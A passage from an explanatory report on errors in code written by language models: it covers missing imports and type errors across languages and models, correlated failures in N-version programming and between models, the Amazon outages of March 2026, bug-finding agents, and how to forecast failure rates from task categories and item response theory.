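| Missing import | 3,795 (56.6%) | 2,432 (35.5%) | 2,656 (20.5%) | 292 (8.1%) |
| Incompatible types | 1,358 (20.3%) | 1,497 (21.9%) | 5,616 (43.4%) | 1,551 (43.0%) |
| All compilation errors | 6,706 | 6,850 | 12,942 | 3,611 |

An import is a line that makes part of a library available to the program. GPT-4.1-mini left one out of a C++ program that began like this:

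```cpp
#include <iostream>
#include <bitset>

int main() {
    uint32_t a, b;
```

The type `uint32_t`, a whole number stored in 32 bits, is defined in `cstdint`, a part of the library, so the program needs a third line, `#include <cstdint>`. C++ requires an import for almost everything, even printing text, whereas Java makes its most basic library available automatically. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that models omit fewer imports in Java because Java requires fewer. There were 13 times as many missing imports in C++ as in Java, which fits this explanation.

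The compiler version may also matter. Some older versions of GCC, a widely used C++ compiler, accept the program above because `iostream` includes `cstdint` indirectly. GCC 13, released in 2023, removed many such indirect includes. A model could have learned to omit `#include <cstdint>` from older code that compiled without it. Compiling the same programs with an older and a newer version of GCC would show how many of the errors depend on this change.

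Java and C++ have nearly the same number of incompatible-type errors. These errors make up twice as large a share of the total in Java only because Java has so few missing imports. Rust, which has stricter type rules, has about four times as many incompatible-type errors as either language.

A language can also affect which defects people notice. Rust programs crashed 2,508 times because a number became too large for its type, compared with 62 times in C++. Rust stops the program when this happens if its overflow checks are on, while C++ normally continues with a wrong number. Building the Rust programs in release mode, which leaves the checks off by default, would prevent most of these crashes but leave the defects in the code.

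Comparing models within C++ removes the differences between languages:

| Model | Missing imports | Other compilation errors | Missing imports as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 532 | 39 | 93.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 198 | 149 | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 571 | 448 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 542 | 428 | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,331 | 1,155 | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 620 | 591 | 51.2% |
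| gpt-oss:120b | 1 | 101 | 1.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash left out about as many imports as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 or Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. Missing imports make up such a high share of its compilation errors because it made hardly any others, so a search for the cause should not start with what is peculiar to Gemini.

gpt-oss:120b left out only one import, so its result is a real difference. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the models' training data or methods may differ. For example, some models may have seen more LeetCode solutions, which often lack imports. But gpt-oss:120b is also much larger than the open models in the table, and it writes out reasoning before it answers. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

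The two 14B Qwen models make a better comparison because they are the same size and Qwen2.5-Coder is Qwen2.5 with additional training on code. The coding model made 61% fewer compilation errors in C++. Missing imports fell by 59%, incompatible types by 60% and calls to undeclared functions by 63%, so the mix of errors stayed almost the same. The coding model also made 41% fewer runtime errors in Java, again with a similar mix. The additional training seems to have reduced a cause shared by many kinds of error. If the model had only learned which imports C++ needs, missing imports should have fallen much more than the other errors.

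### Asking the model to reason first

Nogueira and colleagues also gave the same models the same problems with only the prompt changed, asking them to reason step by step before writing the code. In C++, compilation errors fell from 6,706 to 5,909, and the share that were missing imports fell from 56.6% to 40.7%. The number of missing imports therefore dropped by more than a third, from 3,795 to about 2,400. Changing the suspected condition shrank the category, so the absence of explicit reasoning is a cause of many missing imports in these models.

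One possible reason is the order in which a model writes a program. Imports come at the top of a C++ file, so a model that starts writing immediately has to choose them before writing the code that needs them. A model that plans first can work out which ones it will need. To test this, a researcher could have the model write the body of the program first and the imports last, then use software to move them to the top. If missing imports then became as rare without reasoning as they are with it, the order of writing would be a good explanation.

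The new prompt didn't reduce every kind of error. Calls to undeclared functions rose from 454 to about 740. Nogueira and colleagues think reasoning leads models to write more elaborate programs, with more opportunities for such mistakes. In Java, the mix of runtime errors hardly changed and their total rose slightly, from 4,051 to 4,090.

### What models repaired after feedback

In another part of the study, a model whose program failed received feedback and could try again up to twice. The researchers counted an error as fully fixed only if the new program passed every test. If the error had gone but the program still failed, they counted it as partially fixed. Adding the two figures gives the share of cases in which the original compilation error disappeared:

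| Compilation error | Original error gone | Fully fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised variable | 78% | 15.4% |
| Attribute that doesn't exist | 84% | 14.3% |
| Missing public class (Java) | 98% | 14.1% |
| Unmet type requirement (Rust) | 82% | 13.0% |
| Ownership or lifetime error (Rust) | 66% | 12.9% |
| Missing import | 80% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared function | 86% | 7.9% |
| Incompatible types | 66% | 7.8% |
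| Undeclared variable | 76% | 5.3% |

Nogueira and colleagues attribute the gap between the first six types and the last three to the repair each type needs. Fixing a missing import takes one additional line, while fixing a type mismatch may require the model to take into account how the program uses a value elsewhere.

The other column of the table only partly supports this explanation. The models removed undeclared functions slightly more often than missing imports, but the resulting programs passed their tests less often. So the models could usually repair the call, but something else in the program was still wrong. Ownership errors in Rust don't fit the explanation well either. They often involve several parts of a program and were among the hardest to remove, yet they belong to the group with the higher rate of full repairs.

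Problem difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Missing imports made up 38.9% of compilation errors on the easiest problems and 25.7% on the hardest, while the share of undeclared variables rose from 4.4% to 7.9%. A program with a missing import is therefore more likely to come from an easy problem than one with an undeclared variable, and the rest of its code is more likely to be correct. Comparing repairs among problems of the same difficulty would show how much of the gap remains.

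Runtime errors were harder to repair. For every common type, fewer than 10% of the programs passed all their tests after the attempted repair. Most programs still crashed or no longer compiled.

Feedback also comes after the model has made the mistake, so a successful repair can at most make some causes less likely. If a model adds the right import right after receiving an error message, missing knowledge of that import probably didn't cause the mistake, unless the message named the import, as compiler messages sometimes do.

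### Amazon's outages in March 2026

When software fails in production, investigators usually have to reconstruct the cause from a single event. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million in another on March 5.

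The *Financial Times* saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. According to its report, carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the reference to these changes had been deleted by the time of the meeting. It could have been deleted because it was wrong or because someone found it embarrassing.

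Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. The note covered several months and Amazon's reply about a week, and a change can be AI-assisted if a person makes it on an AI tool's advice. Tufano and colleagues cite the note as a sign that the risks of AI-generated code are more than hypothetical, but if Amazon's account is accurate, the one incident it describes involved no AI-generated code. None of these accounts identifies the faulty code or setting, so nobody outside Amazon can assign the defect to a category.

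In Amazon's account, the tool relied on an out-of-date wiki, the engineer followed the tool's advice, and the systems let one mistake affect many customers. Without that advice, the engineer might not have made the mistake, so it is hard to see how the cause could be entirely unrelated to AI. But the engineer might also have reached the same wrong conclusion by reading the wiki directly. The published accounts aren't detailed enough to decide between these possibilities.

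One incident out of four is also weak evidence about whether AI tools make outages more likely. If engineers used such tools for half of all changes, about two of the four incidents would involve them even if the tools had no effect. To measure the effect, Amazon would have to compare the number of outages per thousand changes with and without AI tools, for changes of similar size and risk.

Amazon's response won't show whether AI caused the outages either. Canadian Occupational Safety reports a 90-day period of stricter reviews, more documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. If the stricter rules apply to critical changes whether or not AI was involved, fewer outages afterwards would be evidence that careful reviews help, but not that AI was the cause. Outages would probably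 become rarer after such a bad week anyway. Amazon could learn more by introducing the rules in a random half of the systems first and recording which changes involved AI. Comparing the two halves would show whether the reviews prevent outages, and whether they prevent more when engineers have used AI tools.

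## Do different models make the same errors?

People often use a second language model to catch the mistakes of the first. The second model may write its own version of a program for comparison, vote on the right output, or review the first model's code. In each role, it helps only where its errors differ from the first model's.

Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, B fails on 10% of the tasks that A gets wrong, just as it does on the rest, so both fail on 10 tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both fail on many more:

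1,000 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 82

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 882 |
| Only A wrong | 90 | 18 |
| Only B wrong | 90 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 82 |

Suppose also that whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers would then expose 90 of A's 100 errors if the models' errors are independent, but only 18 if they are correlated. Each model has a 90% pass rate in both cases, so pass rates can't be used to tell the cases apart. Agreement can also be misleading, because the correlated models agree on more tasks than the independent ones (964 compared with 820), but a larger share of the answers they agree on is wrong (8.5% compared with 1.2%).

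Two models can make the same kinds of error without failing on the same tasks. The benchmark study *Tests as Prompt* (2025) found that no model was immune to any of seven error types, but a second model might still have solved the tasks that the first one failed. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which different models, and even different sizes of one model, tended to produce different types of bug on the same task. A second model is of limited use if both programs are wrong, even when their bugs differ. Researchers have to compare results task by task or input by input to measure how much a second model helps.

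### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced a similar question about human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more should fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

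Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using a single set for every program could have filtered out mistakes they shared.

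They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that two or more programs should have failed together on 127 inputs. Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many.

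The students could have produced this result by making different mistakes, because if some inputs are harder than others, programs will tend to fail together on the hard ones. Knight and Leveson suspected that parts of a problem can be inherently difficult, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had caused them the most trouble.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use the method with care and allow for dependent errors when they calculate its reliability, but they didn't reject it.

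### The same specification given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models and five agent tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429.

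That is 3.7 times the expected number, much lower than the students' ratio, but it is no evidence that agents fail more independently than students. One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for most of the expected overlap. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and at least 419 shared failures would remain, more than 13 times as many.

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one geometric test, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions of the program calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

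The published counts of matching pairs imply that, of the 21 programs that ever failed, 16 failed on exactly the same inputs. These 16 include programs in different languages and from different agent tools. A defect profile would show only part of this. A labeller could reasonably assign the ODC type Algorithm to both the circle mistake and the wrong radius formula that Ron and colleagues found elsewhere.

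Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting the worst program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. Failures still occurred in 32% of the groups, compared with 44% of single programs. If two of the three programs contain the circle mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote.

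### Correlated failures on contest problems

Because a single specification could be unusual, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest problems, 12 models and five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, so that hopelessly wrong programs would not dominate the comparison.

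The measure compares two programs on the same tests. If one fails 4 of 10 tests and the other fails 5, we would expect them to share 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures by chance. The score is the number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation of the shared failures under chance. Two shared failures would give a score of 0, and four would give about 2.4.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and using more tests raises the score even if the correlation stays the same. Some tests are also harder than others, which increases the overlap without any shared mistake.

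The researchers looked for shared mistakes directly by reading about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they evaluated a grid by totals such as its dimensions and ignored how its values were arranged. The same wrong idea can therefore make programs fail on different inputs. For another problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a step that a single calculation could have replaced. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this defect, and the strongest models wrote none.

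Using different models reduced the overlap in errors but didn't remove it. Voting among three programs achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when all three came from the same model, and 44% when they came from at least two models. Changing the prompt made little difference. Even the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss:120b, reached only 97% in three-way votes, less than the 98% that gpt-oss:120b reached alone.

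Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. That study mostly used multiple-choice questions, where accurate models may err mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. There is no good basis yet for predicting whether the strongest coding models will make increasingly similar errors.

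Models' errors are also strongly correlated outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. These numbers don't carry over directly to code. Two models that choose at random among three wrong options will agree a third of the time, but a program can be wrong in far more ways.

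### Unused parameters

The paired study by Improta and colleagues, in which three models rewrote human functions, offers another kind of evidence. Unused parameters, so common in the models' Python code, were also common in C and, for two of the models, in Java. The approximate numbers of warnings were:

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
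| Java | Not in top five | Not in top five | 9,000 | 25,000 |
| C | 17,000 | 23,000 | 88,000 | 53,000 |

("Not in top five" means that the warning wasn't among the author's five most common.)

Improta and colleagues suggest that models share a failure mode, copying parameters from the prompt without using them in the function. The pattern is clear for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. For the OpenAI models, it is weak in Python and C, where their code had only 20% to 30% more warnings of this kind than human-written code, and it doesn't stand out in Java.

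The prompt may explain much of the similarity, because every model received the same parameter list and short docstring. Unfinished functions could also contribute. Qwen2.5-Coder's Python code had 31,000 warnings about unnecessary `pass` statements, which programmers often use as placeholders. A function with three parameters and no working code would produce three warnings about unused parameters.

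The totals also don't show whether the models left the same parameters unused. Researchers could check by counting how often two models leave the same parameter unused when writing the same function, and comparing that with how often it would happen by chance.

### How similar is the models' code?

Improta and colleagues also measured how predictable human code and each language model's code are. They used simple statistical models that estimate the next token from the previous five by counting sequences in a body of code. For example, the next token after `for i in range` is nearly always an opening bracket. They trained one statistical model on human code and one on each language model's code, then tested each on code it hadn't seen.

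Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit, and if it gave 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits. Perplexity expresses the average as a number of equally likely choices, so an average of 3 bits means a perplexity of 2³ = 8.

In Python, the statistical model trained on GPT-3.5's code had a perplexity of 38 on other code by GPT-3.5, 31 on DeepSeek-Coder's code and between 88 and 89 on human code. DeepSeek-Coder's score is lower than GPT-3.5's because its code is very repetitive, so almost any statistical model predicts it fairly well. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted each source's score on its own code before calculating the distances between sources. In all three languages, the code from the three language models then formed one group, separate from the human code.

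Part of this gap may come from comparing single models with many programmers. The human Python functions came from 12,632 repositories, whose programmers have different habits and refer to different projects. When the researchers replaced names and values with general placeholders, the gap shrank considerably, but human Python was still the least predictable, at about 0.95 bits per token compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the models.

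A similar style doesn't prove that two models have the same defects. Changing `i < n` to `i <= n` can break a loop, but it has almost no effect on a style measure averaged over millions of tokens. Programs can also share a defect without looking alike, as the circle mistake in Pascal and Rust shows. Improta and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, the predictability of code was only weakly linked to its number of defect warnings. In Python, more predictable code had slightly fewer warnings if people wrote it, but more if DeepSeek-Coder or Qwen2.5-Coder wrote it.

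### Estimating errors from disagreement

If two programs give different outputs when only one output is correct, at least one program must be wrong. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this fact to estimate errors without a reference solution. They ask a model to write several programs for the same task, then run the programs on many inputs. Incoherence is the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a random input.

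Incoherence is at most twice the error rate, because two programs disagree only when at least one is wrong, and each is wrong with a probability equal to the error rate. The error rate is therefore at least half the incoherence.

Take `common`, the function that should return a sorted list but loses the order in its last line. Suppose a model writes ten versions, each either correct or with this defect, and that a quarter of the inputs expose the defect:

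| Defective versions | Actual error rate | Incoherence | Minimum error rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 5.25% |
| 8 of 10 | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 of 10 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

If three of the ten versions are defective, the probability that two random picks include one defective and one correct version is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The outputs of such a pair differ on a quarter of the inputs, so the incoherence is 10.5%. With eight defective versions, the error rate is much higher but the incoherence is lower, because both versions in most pairs have the same defect. When all ten are defective, they agree on every input, just as ten correct versions would.

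Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, with ten programs per task. Incoherence, meaning disagreement among the programs, revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. When the programs never disagreed on a task, the average error rate was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% across all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

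More samples help if some of them avoid the mistake. With 50 programs per task instead of ten, GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP rose from 72% to 81%. Choosing tokens more randomly also raised it. But more samples from one model can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Comparing programs from different models could, unless the other models make the same mistake. The 16 programs that failed identically in the interceptor experiment would have an incoherence of zero if compared with one another.

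The method also needs tasks with one correct output for each input. If a task allowed the common elements in any order, two correct programs could disagree. For tasks that meet this condition, incoherence is useful for comparing models. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks with disagreements gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share with errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. A model that repeats the same mistakes more consistently than others could still rank too high.

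### Which bugs do agents find?

A model that reviews code has to find bugs rather than write correct programs. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents using ten different models then looked for bugs without seeing the later fixes.

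The best run found only 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's reports matched one of those bugs. Most of the other reports were still valid. A panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports, and its verdicts agreed with a human check in 93% of the cases where both reached a conclusion.

The researchers sorted the bugs into 33 types. The agents' reports had similar profiles, which differed considerably from the profile of the maintainers' fixes:

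| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a kind of input the program should support | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Agents reported more local logic faults, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete input handling and errors in the interface that other programs use. An agent can spot a wrong comparison by reading one line, but to notice a missing branch it has to know what the program should accept, which maintainers may learn from users' complaints. Maintainers also choose what to fix, so the difference partly reflects their priorities.

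Agents also tended to find the same individual bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and compared nine of the runs with the findings of other models. The other models found 5% of the maintainers' bugs that none of the nine runs had found, but 87% of those that all nine had found. If the other models had found bugs at random within each type, these figures would have been between 12% and 17%. Some bugs are probably easier to find, but a second reviewer still adds less than its own detection rate would suggest.

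PROBE doesn't show which bugs agents write. Its bugs came from existing projects, and an agent that often reports wrong comparisons could rarely write them. But if most models overlook missing branches, a second model is a poor safeguard against them, whoever wrote the code. To measure this for model-written code, researchers could have several models write and review the same programs, then check whether each model misses its own mistakes more often than another model does, and which mistakes they all miss.

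## Do defect categories predict failures better than pass rates?

Someone planning to use a model may want to predict whether it will fail a particular task, what kind of defect it will write if it fails, or how often it will fail on a different mix of work. Defect categories can help with one of these predictions without helping with the others. A pass rate doesn't show what kinds of defect to expect, but it gives a rough estimate for the other two predictions, so categories are worth the effort there only if they make those predictions more accurate.

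A defect profile can't forecast failures by itself, because it describes only code that has already failed. Suppose a model has failed 100 tasks, 60 of which involved calling another component. Its failure rate on tasks of that kind is 6% if it attempted 1,000 of them and 60% if it attempted 100, but the profile is the same in both cases. The profile gives the chance that a failure belongs to a given category, whereas a forecast needs the chance of failure given features of the task that are known beforehand.

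A forecaster therefore has to sort the tasks, including those the model solved, as well as the defects. Task categories and defect categories can have the same names without matching exactly. For example, code for a task that mainly requires connecting two components may still fail because of a wrong algorithm.

### Forecasting failures on a new mix of work

If a team knows how often a model fails in each category of task, it can forecast the failure rate on any mix of those categories:

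forecast failure rate = sum over all categories of (category's share of the new work × model's failure rate in that category)

Take two invented models, C and D, and a benchmark with equal numbers of algorithm tasks and interface tasks:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm tasks failed | 10% | 30% |
| Interface tasks failed | 30% | 10% |
| **Pass rate on the benchmark** | **80%** | **80%** |

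Suppose a company's work consists of 80% interface tasks and 20% algorithm tasks. The forecasts are:

C: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

D: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

Someone with only the pass rates would expect both models to fail 20% of the time. With the category rates, the company would choose D and expect just over half as many failures as with C.

The category rates come from fewer tasks than the overall rate, so they are less certain. With 50 tasks per category, a failure rate of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, and a failure rate of 10% has one of 4.2 points. For model C, the standard error of the forecast is:

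√((0.2 × 4.2)² + (0.8 × 6.5)²) = 5.3 points

The 95% range is about twice that on either side, so the forecast runs from 16% to 36% for C and from 7% to 21% for D. The 12-point difference between the models has a margin of about 12.5 points, so even a difference this large could just about be due to chance. Halving the margin would require four times as many tasks.

Small samples can make the category forecast worse than one based on the plain pass rate. Suppose a model's true failure rates in the two categories are 18% and 22%, instead of model C's 10% and 30%. It would then fail on 21.2% of the company's work. A forecast from the overall rate, which would average 20%, would typically be wrong by 4.2 points, nearly all of it from sampling error. The category forecast would be right on average but typically wrong by 4.8 points, because it relies mainly on the 50 interface tasks. For model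 C, the typical error is 7.1 points with the overall rate and 5.3 with the category rates. Categories improve the forecast only when the differences between their failure rates are large compared with the sampling error.

Benchmarks that report many categories often have few tasks in each. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) has 602 Python problems in 24 categories, an average of 25 in each. GPT-4.1's overall score of 90.5% has a margin of error of 2.1 points. For a model that fails 10% of the problems in a category of 25, the margin is about 12 points. Someone comparing models across all 24 categories would find many apparent strengths and weaknesses that would disappear in a second test.

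### Ranking tasks by risk

To forecast failure on individual tasks, a predictor has to give some tasks a higher risk than others. Researchers often measure how well it does this by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model's pass rate assigns the same risk to all its tasks, so the pass rate's AUROC for that model is always 0.5.

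*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two Django tasks to show that a predictor can have a high AUROC without being able to tell which runs of a task will fail. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the harder task a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones makes 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and ties on 18, so its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. But within either task its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every run the same risk.

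Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same with real predictors. They used 3,492 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Each model had attempted each issue once, and 994 runs had failed. The researchers trained predictors to read what an agent had written and done so far and estimate its risk of failure. They compared these with two scores that ignore the run. One was the difficulty of the issue, measured by the share of 16 other models that had failed it, and the other was the failure rate of the model making the attempt. These are the results for the 2,840 runs still in progress after 20 steps:

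| Basis for the prediction | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, runs on the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Failure rate of the model | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty and model together | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| What the agent did in the run | 0.62–0.63 | 0.60–0.61 |

Difficulty alone predicted outcomes far better than a predictor's reading of the run. Adding that reading to difficulty and model identity barely improved the AUROC. The predictors seem to have learned mainly to recognise weak models from their behaviour. When a weaker model had solved an issue that a stronger one had failed, they ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

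This difficulty score can't be used for new work because it requires the results of 16 other models on the same issue. Some of the measured difficulty may also come from the benchmark itself, since SWE-bench Verified contains tasks whose tests reject correct patches. The results still show that failure on this benchmark is predictable mostly from the task, and that knowing a model's overall ability adds comparatively little.

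Reading the run could still help in other settings. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. Early in a run, existing predictors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 when the task and model were the same. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents. They estimated that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. With a fixed budget, choosing which tasks to spend it on worked better than stopping doubtful runs.

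### How much depends on a model's particular strengths?

Models C and D have the same overall ability and differ only in what they are good at. If real models differed only in overall ability, a team would not need separate category rates for each model. It could measure how difficult each category is for models in general and adjust for the overall ability of the model it uses.

Shi and Assunção estimated the size of these strengths in a pilot with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model had attempted each of 522 issues at least four times. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited than the other to particular issues.

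Such strengths were real but rare. The researchers divided the runs into halves and identified the issues on which the generally weaker model did better in the first half. It did better again in the second half on 44% of those issues, compared with 19% expected by chance, but these repeated results involved only about 15 of the 522 issues. Choosing the better model for each issue based on one half of the runs improved success in the other half by just 0.09 percentage points.

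This limits how much a company can gain by sending each task to the model that seems best suited to it. It also limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single attempt, because 42% of the variation occurred between attempts by the same model on the same issue.

But 4.6% of the variation can still matter for a large batch of work. In the example of C and D, each model's failure rate in a category is 10 points away from the average of 20%. The variance due to their particular strengths is therefore 0.1² = 0.01, while the total variance of an outcome that fails 20% of the time is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Their strengths account for only 6% of the variation, yet the forecast failure rates for the company's work are 26% and 14%. That difference is hard to see on one task, because so much else affects the outcome, but over 1,000 tasks it would mean about 120 more failures.

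Whether the strengths of real models add up in this way depends on how those strengths are distributed. An advantage on a whole category of issues carries over to new issues of the same kind, while an advantage on 15 unrelated issues mostly disappears in category averages. Shi and Assunção didn't sort the issues by category, so we can't tell from their pilot which kind of advantage the models had. The models also came from one family, and all the tasks were repository issues. Models from different companies might have more distinct strengths, especially on work as varied as database queries, web pages and numerical software.

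### Item response theory and task features

Psychologists faced a similar problem in school examinations. A student's percentage depends on how hard the questions were, so percentages from different exams aren't comparable. Item response theory deals with this by estimating an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success is:

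P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A coding agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of which agents solved which tasks.

The Rasch model can't represent an agent's particular strengths, because it gives each task a single difficulty for all agents. If C and D were the only models in the data, it would give them the same ability and give algorithm and interface tasks the same average difficulty, so it would forecast a 20% failure rate for both models on any mix of these tasks. More complex versions give each agent several abilities, but estimating them takes more data.

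The basic method also can't predict performance on a task that no agent has attempted, because it has no results to estimate the difficulty from. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulty from features of the task instead. They first fitted a Rasch model to published results from four coding benchmarks. A language model then rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it required and how easy it was to check the result, and another model turned the task's text into a list of numbers. The researchers fitted a linear formula on tasks with known results to predict difficulty from these features. They then combined the predicted difficulty with each agent's estimated ability to predict its chance of success on held-back tasks.

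They compared this with assigning every task the agent's average success rate, which amounts to forecasting from a pass rate. The table gives AUROC values:

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Ratings from the task description | All features | Difficulty estimated from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
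| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a command-line terminal) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The average success rate scores above 0.5 here because each figure covers many agents, and the rate separates strong agents from weak ones. For a single agent, it would still score 0.5.

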